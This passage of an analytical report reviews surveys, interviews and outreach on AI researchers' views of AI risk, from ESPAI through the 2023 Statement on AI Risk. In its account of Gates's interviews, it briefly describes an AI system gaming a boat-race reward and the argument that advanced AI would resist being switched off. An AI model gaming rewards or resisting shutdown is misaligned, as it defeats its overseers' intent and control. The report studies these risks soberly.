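ESPAI cannot show whether individual researchers changed their minds. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) tried to find out, as they report in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In 2019 they wrote again to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 round. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same people's 2016 answers. As a group, the 49 had put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2062, but in 2019 they gave the same chance by 2076. With so few people, a shift of 14 years could easily be chance. The panel also ended too early to test the 2022 efforts, and it compared people's forecasts of dates, not their views on risks. But nearly a quarter of the people contacted replied, a higher share than in any ESPAI round since 2022, so a panel on attitudes to safety looks feasible.

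Most of the 2019 respondents were new people from NeurIPS and ICML. Together with the panel, 373 people divided 100% among the five long-run outcomes that ESPAI uses. Their median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI 2022. This difference may not reflect a rise in concern, because the ESPAI median was already 5% in 2016. The new people in 2019 were also judging a less powerful technology, machines that beat the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks, while ESPAI asks about machines that can do every task. Even if concern did rise by the summer of 2022, the rise would have come before most of the 2022 efforts.

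*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also reports how familiar respondents to the same 2019 survey were with AI safety, on a scale from "not familiar at all (first time hearing of the concept)" to "very familiar (worked on the topic)". Only 3% chose the lowest answer, and 15% chose the highest. If respondents took the wording literally, about one in seven authors at these two conferences had already worked on safety in 2019, nearly half of Hendrycks's one-third target. But the survey defined safety broadly, so many of these people were probably doing research they would have done anyway.

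In 2019, 59% of respondents already agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss a paper's ethical implications before publishing it. Agreement was higher among those who knew more about safety or wanted it to have higher priority.

The other early survey covered natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022 and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. Respondents split almost exactly in half on questions about the importance of AGI. Field-builders had worried that the term "AGI" would alienate academic readers, but about half of the respondents already took the subject seriously, months before ChatGPT. The split does not show how many of them feared AGI or wanted more safety research.

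Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how their colleagues would answer. The predictions were sometimes badly wrong, and respondents greatly overestimated, for example, how many of their colleagues believed that larger models would solve real-world problems. This method would suit a study of the 2022 efforts better than most, because a safety culture depends partly on what people think their colleagues will respect. A researcher who privately worries about AI but expects others to dismiss the worry may keep quiet. Asking researchers to predict their colleagues' views on safety, both before and after 2022, would have shown whether that expectation changed, even if private opinions did not.

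### What researchers name without a list

ESPAI relies on closed questions, which ask for a number or a choice from fixed answers. The largest survey to use an open question, which people answer in their own words, was by a team at University College London (UCL). The team first published results in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

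The UCL team drew its sample from authors who had posted AI papers to an online preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. This group is broader than the authors at the major venues and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team emailed 99,516 people in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included an answer to the open question. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The researchers tried topic-modelling software on the answers but found it unhelpful, so they read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, putting some in two or three.

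| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, by criminals or others who intend harm | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety, without further detail | 1.6% |
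| Disempowerment, or loss of human agency | 1.0% |

The survey's best-known result is the 3.4% for existential risk, usually rounded to 3%. This figure leaves out some people whose worries closely resembled those of the 2022 group. For example, one respondent feared that people would let AI make high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it was aligned with human interests, which the team classed under alignment and control. The last five categories in the table add up to 12%, but an answer could fall into several categories, so between 4% and 12% of people gave at least one such answer. Some of the vaguer answers may have had nothing to do with catastrophe, so 12% is a generous upper limit. Far more people worried about what humans would do with AI, with nearly a quarter of answers mentioning malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

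Of the 51% of respondents who agreed that AGI was inevitable, only 5% named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. Hype was a more common worry among those who did not think AGI inevitable, at 10% compared with 2%.

The UCL survey's low response rate is the most obvious reason for caution. O'Donovan and colleagues give a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, gives 4%, which matches the number of responses analysed. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 15% for ESPAI 2023, which counts everyone who answered at least one question. Counting only completed surveys, the rate was about 5% for UCL and 14% for ESPAI. Part of this gap is probably because ESPAI paid its respondents and the UCL team did not.

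A low response rate matters only if the people who answered differ from those who did not. If existential risk were the main worry of 10% of researchers, those researchers would have to be about a third as likely as everyone else to take part to produce the survey figure of 3.4%. This seems unlikely, because people who worry about AI risk tend to be keen to answer surveys about it. The true figure could be a few points higher or lower, but existential risk is very unlikely to be a leading worry in this population.

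Responsible AI UK's article for the public on the same survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answered its own title with "Our survey suggests not". The open question cannot support this conclusion, because naming one worry does not show how much a person worries about everything else.

### How 10% and 3% can both be right

In ESPAI 2023, close to half of those who answered the general question about extinction gave it at least a 10% chance. In the UCL survey less than a year later, about 3% named existential risk as their main worry. The two samples differ, but the same person could easily give extinction a 10% chance and name something else as their main worry.

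A researcher who builds image generators might think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction or something similar, probably decades from now and in a way she can't describe. She might also be certain that fake images are misleading voters today, and suspect that some of them come from systems like hers. She would write 10% if AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction. If the UCL team asked what one thing worried her most, she would write "deepfakes", which the team would record as misinformation. Both answers would be honest, and she might have said that extinction worried her too if the team had asked.

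There is still some tension between her answers. If she multiplied how bad each harm would be by its probability, misinformation would rank higher only if she thought extinction less than ten times as bad, which hardly anyone thinks. One explanation is that people do not worry in proportion to expected harm. They worry more about harms that are happening now, that they can picture, or that they feel partly responsible for. The other is that she gave the 10% figure without much thought because a form required a number.

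Critics of ESPAI favour the second explanation. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". O’Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are and how much they disagree. These are good reasons not to treat the medians as forecasts, but weaker reasons to dismiss the answers as evidence of attitudes, because a researcher who thought the idea absurd could have written zero.

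The open-ended question is the more demanding test of the 2022 efforts, because someone can accept that a risk is real after hearing one good argument and then seldom think about it again. Hendrycks wanted safety to be a normal concern in the community, so one would expect it to come readily to members' minds. In the summer of 2024 it came to mind for few of them, at least if safety means preventing advanced AI from escaping human control. But nobody had put the same question to a similar sample before 2022. If the share was 1% then, the efforts may have coincided with a large increase, and if it was 5%, with a decrease.

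Closed questions that cover many risks at once don't force respondents to choose between them. ESPAI used a list of scenarios in this way, and its respondents put misinformation and misuse above powerful AI with badly set goals. The UCL answers gave the same order, which is the best-supported result in this group of studies.

A panel of experts ranked the risks in a different order. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 international AI experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts judged dangerous capabilities and competition between developers the most severe risks for the next five years, and also put false information in the top five. They gave dangerous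 capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm in that time if no new safeguards were added.

That figure looks much higher than ESPAI's estimates, but catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, far short of extinction. The experts were also not a sample of ML authors, and they had read one another's arguments before giving their final ratings, so it's unclear whether their greater concern about AI's own capabilities comes from the later date, the choice of experts or the discussion.

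Researchers who see serious risks often see great benefits too. O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 9% of their respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. They also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), who classed 40.9% as ambivalent because they saw both high risks and high benefits. Someone like this could support both more safety research and faster progress, which would help explain why ESPAI finds a large majority for more safety research but an even split on faster progress.

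### A small poll in October 2026

In the most recent poll, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech.ro's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, all the respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI or ML, including preprints.

The poll is useful mainly because the same people answered both kinds of question. When asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious uses such as cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, according to a French account, Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Another 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power and economic upheaval. That leaves about 34% for all other answers, including AI with goals that conflict with human intentions. But more than 40% gave at least a 10%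 chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, so at least 6% of respondents must have done so while naming malicious use or structural effects as the main danger. Some of them may have expected malicious use to cause the catastrophe, for example through a biological weapon. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe therefore does not show that someone fears losing control of AI.

The poll also found that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. In ESPAI 2024, only about a third said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may have changed sharply between the two surveys, since an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the danger to humanity in the September before the poll.

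But 103 people are too few to establish it. Even with a random sample, the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points either way, and a small online poll can easily attract people with strong views. The questions also differed. Cybernews asked what should happen to the most powerful models, while AI Impacts asked about progress in general. The poll gives a rough estimate of opinion in October 2026 but doesn't show whether opinion has changed.

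### Knowing the arguments

Severin Field surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), where "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field asked how well they knew the central ideas of AI safety and how convincing they found various accounts of how AI could cause a disaster. Many were highly skilled in ML but had little exposure to AI safety ideas. Those who knew least about these ideas were also the least worried, so low concern might reflect lack of exposure more than disagreement.

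This need not conflict with the 2019 survey, in which almost everyone had heard of AI safety. Those respondents rated their familiarity with a broad field, and people can be familiar with it without knowing the arguments about existential risk. The 2022 efforts often kept those arguments in the background, so even the researchers they reached may not have encountered them. It is also possible that the efforts didn't reach most researchers.

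Field interprets the link between familiarity and concern as a sign that gaps in knowledge influence how people judge the risk. The survey cannot establish this, because worried researchers may read more about safety. The same problem applies to the similar link in ESPAI. Field's survey also took only one measurement, so it cannot show whether knowledge of safety ideas had spread since 2022. Testing whether explanations change minds requires an experiment.

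The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for its 2025 presidential panel on the future of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 475 of its members took part. Given a choice, 77% preferred to design AI systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. The 77% is close to the roughly 70% in ESPAI who want more safety research, but it is weaker evidence of concern, because "acceptable" can mean whatever the respondent likes and few people would argue for an unacceptable balance. Respondents could also have chosen the first option because they thought AGI was a distraction. In the same survey, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

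### Interviews with people close to the largest models

Interviews can reach people who work on the most advanced systems, whom ESPAI and similar surveys mostly miss. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at companies building the most capable models and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

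The interviews were about AI systems that do AI research. If such systems helped build better successors, which then did the same, progress might accelerate beyond human control, a scenario known as an intelligence explosion. The interviewers asked whether participants expected AI research to be automated, how companies would handle it, and what risks and remedies they saw. Twenty of the 25 participants identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

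The 80% figure cannot safely be generalised because of how the team found its participants. It invited 182 people. Seven of those who accepted had written papers that the team found by searching for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from conference workshops, including workshops on self-improving models and AI agents for science. Ten came from personal networks and recommendations, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who write about self-improving AI, or who know people in AI safety, are more likely than most to think self-improving AI is important. The team reduced this bias, but did not remove it, by looking for critics of the idea and asking participants to suggest people who disagreed with them.

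Some of the counts are also uncertain because the team used Claude, an AI model, to classify participants' positions from the anonymised transcripts for its charts. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies whose staff took part. The options included "unsure", but a model may still classify a hesitant, qualified remark as a firm position.

The participants' views are more informative than the number who held each one. Their most frequent concerns were concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view, not only machines with the wrong goals. Nearly all of them favoured measures to make companies more transparent, but they were split over whether governments should set red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them. Researchers at the leading companies also took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. If that difference holds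 more widely, surveys that find participants through conference papers may understate concern about this risk among the people closest to it.

These interviews cannot show whether such views were new. Gates's 2022 interviews used a different group and a different script, so the two sets do not form a before-and-after comparison. By 2025 the participants had also seen AI systems take over a growing share of ordinary programming, which gave them a reason to worry about automated research even if they had never encountered an argument from the 2022 efforts.

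## Trials of persuasion and training

A few field-builders tried to follow the people they reached to see whether they changed their minds. Their results are the only evidence that ties a particular effort to a particular person's change of mind. The table includes Arkose, a non-profit that Gates founded after the 2022 interviews to offer ML professionals one-to-one calls about AI safety.

| Project | People reached | Outcome | Who measured it, and when |
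|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's interviews, 2022 | 97 | Lasting effect on beliefs; new actions at work | The interviewer, five to six months later |
| Study of safety readings | About 28 | Ratings of eight texts and talks | Two field-builders, one of whom had given one of the talks |
| CAIS events at NeurIPS | Several hundred at each | Estimated years of extra safety research | CAIS, from staff and organisers' judgement |
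| Arkose's calls, 2023–2025 | 311 | Whether the call sped up involvement in AI safety | Arkose, straight after the call |
| Talk at Harvard, 2026 | About 180 | Estimated probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | The speaker and the moderator, the same evening |

None of these projects had a comparison group of similar people who did not take part. The people who measured each project's effect were involved in the project or close to it.

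### One-to-one conversations

Gates recruited most of the 97 interviewees by cold email. The email described a study of how AI researchers see the future of their field and offered payment, but did not mention AI safety. Gates later recalled that usually fewer than 5% replied. At that rate, Gates would have had to email more than 1,800 people to get the 92 interviews with conference authors. Gates thought this way of recruiting had favoured friendly, sociable people who had time to talk or wanted the money. Such people may also be easier to influence than those who ignored the email.

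Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked about the benefits and risks of AI and when a system might be able to do a job like a chief executive's, and then presented two arguments much like Stuart Russell's in ESPAI. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they will have a reason to stop people from switching them off. In *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*, a talk for computer scientists, Gates (2022) illustrated the first argument with a boat-racing game. The designers wanted an AI system to win the race but rewarded it for points, so it drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished. Together, the arguments suggest that people might have only one chance to get a powerful system's goals right.

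Participants were divided on both arguments. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, some thought developers would solve the problem as part of their normal work, or that testing would catch faults before release. Others replied that humans are badly aligned too, or that alignment does not have to be perfect. Many of those who rejected the second argument thought nobody would design a system with such incentives, or that human oversight would be enough. Seventeen participants were more worried about people misusing AI than about AI with the wrong goals, and ESPAI and the UCL survey also found more concern about misuse.

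In several of these objections, researchers accept that there is a problem but assume that someone will deal with it. These objections give researchers a reason not to work on safety themselves, even if they want society to do more of it.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the participants and 82 replied. Gates reported in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. If all 82 answered both questions, that is about 42 and 12 people.

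These answers date from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, so its release cannot explain them. But other striking systems appeared between the interviews and the follow-up, including DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions. Participants had to judge how much of any change was due to the interview, and they gave their answers to the person who had interviewed and paid them. The question also allowed only yes or no, so a participant who had become more certain that the danger was exaggerated could truthfully have answered yes.

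Participants who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people, where 1 is perfect agreement). This makes random answers unlikely and is some evidence that participants were not just being polite, although a person eager to please might have said yes both times.

Interest in doing safety research was lower. Gates asked 55 participants, mostly those who had not dismissed the arguments, whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 wanted to learn more, or needed a more specific research question or some incentive. None of the people who later reported a new action at work had expressed this interest in the interview, which Gates found strange. Gates concluded that field-builders should offer researchers concrete problems close to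 their existing work, much as Hendrycks had proposed.

Arkose used this approach on a larger scale. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held calls with 311 people, lasting 37 minutes on average. Its staff introduced the risks, discussed research close to the person's own field and suggested jobs or sources of funding. They also found it useful to stress that safety was a serious field in which people could publish at top conferences.

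Of the 52% who gave feedback straight after the call, 78% said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Even if no one else benefited, that is about 41% of all participants. Most reported gains were small. In Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved*, based on 86 responses, 61.6% of participants reported an acceleration of up to three months, and 13.9% reported three to twelve months. Three people reported a significant change of direction.

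It is unclear what acceleration means for someone who had no plans to work on safety, and such a person cannot easily say how many months a call saved. Arkose judged that 46% of the people it reached by cold email knew nothing about AI safety beforehand. Later behaviour would be better evidence, but when Arkose had held 223 calls, it had only 12 responses to its six-month form. Five respondents had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Some of the 223 calls were too recent for the form, and people with good news may have been more likely to return it, so these responses are weak evidence about participants in general.

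The calls were also hard to expand. Arkose estimated that each call cost about $1,000, and it wrote to between 200 and 500 people a week, of whom 2.3% responded. The response rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after the director changed. Arkose thought this was partly because it had already contacted the most promising people, and partly because the new director's time zone made it harder for Americans to book a call. Arkose closed for lack of funding, but funders gave little or no explanation, so the closure is not good evidence that the calls failed.

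Arkose could have cheaply created a comparison group by making a random half of the people who booked a call wait six months. It could then have asked both halves about their views and research before the half that waited had their calls.

### What texts and talks can change

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns paid about 28 randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences to go through eight texts and talks introducing AI safety. The participants rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

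The participants gave their highest ratings to *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with three others. They gave their lowest ratings to a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard also did badly. Carlsmith's and Cotra's pieces were popular among effective altruists, and Gates and Burns thought them excellent. The participants wanted to hear from AI researchers and preferred empirical evidence to philosophy. Some disliked the emphasis on existential risk.

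The exact ranking is uncertain. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's own talk scored 5.4, but one commenter calculated that the gap could easily be due to chance. All the participants also went through the material in the same order. They could see who had written it, so they may have been rating the authors' reputations as well as the arguments.

The larger difficulty is that researchers can like a text without being persuaded by it. Commenters on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy them and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn the main arguments. Another thought that a gentle introduction might make people more receptive a year later. Gates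 replied that the team had no data on what researchers thought after seeing different kinds of material.

The study therefore supports only part of the strategy behind the 2022 efforts. Hendrycks and his co-authors had avoided talk of extinction so as not to lose academic readers, and the ratings suggest they were right about those readers' tastes. The ratings can't show whether readers who start with robustness or surprising model behaviour later come to worry about existential risk.

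A before-and-after survey is better suited to measuring persuasion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports one from a Harvard talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. The audience anonymously answered the same questions before and after the event. One was ESPAI's general question about extinction, with the added assumption that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded.

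Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, so the median makes the shift look larger than it was. Most people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. If the event had made no difference and each change was equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 29 of the 35 changes being upwards would be less than one in 10,000.

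The design could also show who moved:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

People who already knew the arguments changed their views less, perhaps because the talk gave them less new information. Gates also saw tentative signs in the interviews that people new to AI safety were more likely to report a lasting effect. Field-builders would therefore change more minds with their first talks to a community than with later ones.

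These results do not carry over easily to ML researchers. People who choose to attend a talk with such a title are already interested, and this audience began with a median estimate of around 50%, compared with 5% in ESPAI 2023. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the measured effect is too large. The second survey took place straight after the talk, when the arguments were fresh and the audience knew which answer the speaker favoured. Gates's follow-up took place months after the interview but had no measurement from before it. A good trial would measure attitudes both beforehand and months later, and would include a comparison group.

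### What CAIS expected from its events

CAIS's published evaluations of its workshops, courses and prizes rely on a model of future research, not on surveys of participants. The model estimates how much safety-relevant research participants would do over their careers with the programme and without it, and takes the difference. One unit of research is roughly a year's work by an average research scientist on adversarial robustness, or on something equally relevant to safety.

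In its simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers and moves 1% of each researcher's work to adversarial robustness for 60 years. This adds 0.6 years of robustness research per person, or 60 years in total. The full model adjusts for seniority, ability, choice of topic and the chance that a researcher leaves AI. It counts one professor as ten research scientists, and reduces the value of research by 20% for each year of delay.

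| Programme | Cost | Estimated extra research years |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social, an informal gathering | $5,200 | 150 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 |

The summer course for undergraduates cost the most and had the smallest estimated benefit. Few undergraduates become professional researchers, and those who do start years later, when their work counts for much less in the model. CAIS replaced the summer course with Introduction to ML Safety, which it expected to be more cost-effective.

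These numbers cannot show that anyone changed direction, because the model assumes the change. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, CAIS assumed that 2% of the later research by participating scientists, professors and doctoral students would move towards trojans. It based such values on the judgement of staff and organisers. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* described the assumptions as "first-pass guesses", and CAIS acknowledged that choosing between two plausible views about which topics matter could change the results more than a thousandfold. One reader was surprised that CAIS expected the social to produce about half a research year per person, even though it counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

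For future evaluations, CAIS recommended the better method of comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. Most of the data is public. An evaluator could, for example, compare the later papers of people who entered the workshop's competition with those of researchers who had published on similar topics but did not enter.

### How far direct contact could move opinion

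CAIS's costs per participant imply that it expected about 550 people at the workshop, 350 at the social and 220 in the Trojan Detection Challenge. Adding Gates's 97 interviewees and the 28 people in the readings study gives 1,245. This count is generous in assuming that nobody took part twice and that everyone was an author at a major venue, but it leaves out people who only read a paper or followed the free course online.

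The 20,066 authors on the ESPAI 2023 mailing list were 92% of the community, which therefore had about 21,800 members. Since about 69% of respondents already wanted more safety research in 2022, only the other 31% could switch to that view. If the people reached were typical, and 51% of those who could switch did so, the same share as reported a lasting effect in Gates's follow-up, the calculation is:

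- people reached who could switch: 1,245 × 0.31 = 386;
- people who did switch: 386 × 0.51 = 197;
- effect on the whole community: 197 / 21,800 = 0.9%.

An effect of 51% is very optimistic for someone who spent a few minutes at a social event. If only 10% of the people outside Gates's interviews changed their minds, the effect on the survey would fall to about 0.2 percentage points. If everyone who could switch did, it would be 1.8 points. All of these estimates are well below the margin of error of about six points for the change in ESPAI between 2022 and 2023. The survey's nearly flat result is therefore compatible with the projects having persuaded many of the people they met.

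The same calculation applies to later outreach. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of ESPAI respondents who gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance rose by about four percentage points. Arkose's 311 calls could account for at most 1.4 of those points, even if all the calls had taken place before the 2024 survey and had raised every participant's estimate from below 10% to at least 10%. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, brought together nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety groups, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Even if all of them had published at the major venues, they would have been less than 1% of the researchers who publish there.

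The effect could exceed these limits if the people who were persuaded went on to persuade others. To produce a six-point rise, each of the 197 people in the optimistic case would have to persuade five or six others who did not already want more safety research. A professor with a large research group might manage this, but it would be hard to do in the year or so between the two surveys. If only 10% changed their minds outside the interviews, each convert would have to persuade about 25 others.

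Supervisors could have more effect over a longer period. A professor who takes up a safety problem may assign it to several doctoral students, who later publish at the major venues and train students of their own. This effect would appear in ESPAI only after some years, and partly because newcomers with different views had joined the field. The evaluations by Gates, Arkose and CAIS followed participants or modelled their careers, but did not check whether participants' students and colleagues had changed their minds.

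Papers and online courses could also reach far more people than any event. But to raise support by six points, they would have had to change about 1,300 authors' minds. If half of the readers who could switch did so, about 8,400 authors, well over a third of the community, would have had to read the material.

A prominent researcher who publicly changes position can reach many colleagues quickly. Gates's interviews suggest that such people were more open to persuasion than Hendrycks and Woodside feared. Participants who accepted the arguments about risk tended to work at higher-ranked universities, and those who rejected them had a lower average h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it. These links are tentative because Gates tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, and some would appear by chance. A few prominent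 converts could still matter more than everyone who attended the workshop, but neither attendance figures nor an average across thousands of authors would reveal them.

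## The 2023 Statement on AI Risk: who signed and why

On 30 May 2023 CAIS published the Statement on AI Risk, a 22-word sentence. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside had cited both men as top researchers whom money alone would not win over. By signing, both publicly endorsed a concern that Hendrycks and his co-authors had only hinted at in 2021.

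### A sentence that many people could sign

David Krueger, an ML researcher then at the University of Cambridge, suggested a single sentence instead of a long letter so that more people could agree with it. Worley (2023), in *Statement on AI Risk*, welcomed the short, narrow wording and noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had signed after declining to sign the pause letter two months earlier. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the best-known advocates of stopping work on advanced AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also signed, while his company was building some of the most advanced AI systems.

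DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that CAIS introduced its one-sentence statement with a preamble more than twice as long. CAIS explained there that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. For something to be common knowledge, everyone must know it and also know that the others know it.

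The difference matters for safety culture because people can misjudge their colleagues' opinions, as Michael and colleagues found among NLP researchers. If two hundred worried professors each say nothing because they expect disapproval, each will take the others' silence as confirmation. Publishing all their names on the same day removes the reason for silence, and nobody has to go first.

Hendrycks described the Statement similarly, saying in Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn* that many researchers had been "silently speaking among each other" and CAIS had to get them to speak openly. He also told the New York Times that even people in AI wrongly believed only a handful of their colleagues held such fears, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*.

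If Hendrycks was right, the Statement mostly revealed opinions that people already held. That would fit ESPAI, in which the median researcher had given an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance since 2016. It fits less well with his and Woodside's 2022 view that most top researchers were unsympathetic to safety. Some prominent people may have been hiding their concern while others changed their minds, and we can't tell which from a list of names.

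CAIS also wanted to reach people outside the field. Hendrycks told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". In *Statement on AI Extinction*, its announcement on an online forum, CAIS said it hoped the Statement would make existential risk a more acceptable subject of debate. One signatory later replied that ChatGPT had made it acceptable to say that AI could be very capable, and that the Statement had done the same for existential risk. This signatory almost always showed the text and selected names in talks to charities, business leaders and officials. This is one person's experience, but other speakers could plausibly use the list in the same way to show officials that they are not alone in their concern.

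### Who signed

More than 350 people had signed the Statement when CAIS published it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). They included 38 members of Google DeepMind (The Spokesman-Review, *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say*) and more than 100 professors of AI. CAIS checked signatures by email or personal contact, so the list is more trustworthy than an ordinary online petition.

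The list then nearly doubled, to about 690 names on the page of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"* (Loosley, 2023), sent to a mailing list on 31 May, reproduces the top entries of an earlier version. Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu are not among them, but both appear near the top of later versions. The counts below come from the job titles and labels beside the 690 or so names, and the groups overlap.

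| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| All signatories | 690 |
| Labelled "AI Scientists" | 310 |
| "AI Scientists" with a professor's title | 160 |
| Staff of Google (including DeepMind), OpenAI or Anthropic | 130 |
| Staff of AI safety organisations and the foundations that support them | 30 |
| Without the "AI Scientists" label | 380 |

More than half of the signatures are therefore not evidence about ML researchers, the group whose attitudes the 2022 efforts set out to change. These signatories include the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, many physicists, lawyers and psychologists, a former president of Estonia, a professor of art and the musician Grimes. Some know a great deal about other dangers, such as Martin Hellman, who helped to invent modern cryptography, and Allison Macfarlane, who once chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

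The "AI Scientists" label is also imprecise. CAIS gave it to a director of marketing science at Meta and to a data scientist who teaches cardiology, but not to two computer science professors, James Mickens of Harvard and Mehran Sahami of Stanford. The number of signatories who publish regularly at the major venues could therefore be somewhat above or below 310.

Some of the field's most prominent researchers signed the statement. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety pointed out that two of them, Hinton and Bengio, were the two most cited computer scientists. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed. So did Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of ML in which systems learn by trial and error. Hendrycks and Woodside had also wanted to win over leading researchers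 in China, and the later list includes at least five professors at institutions in mainland China.

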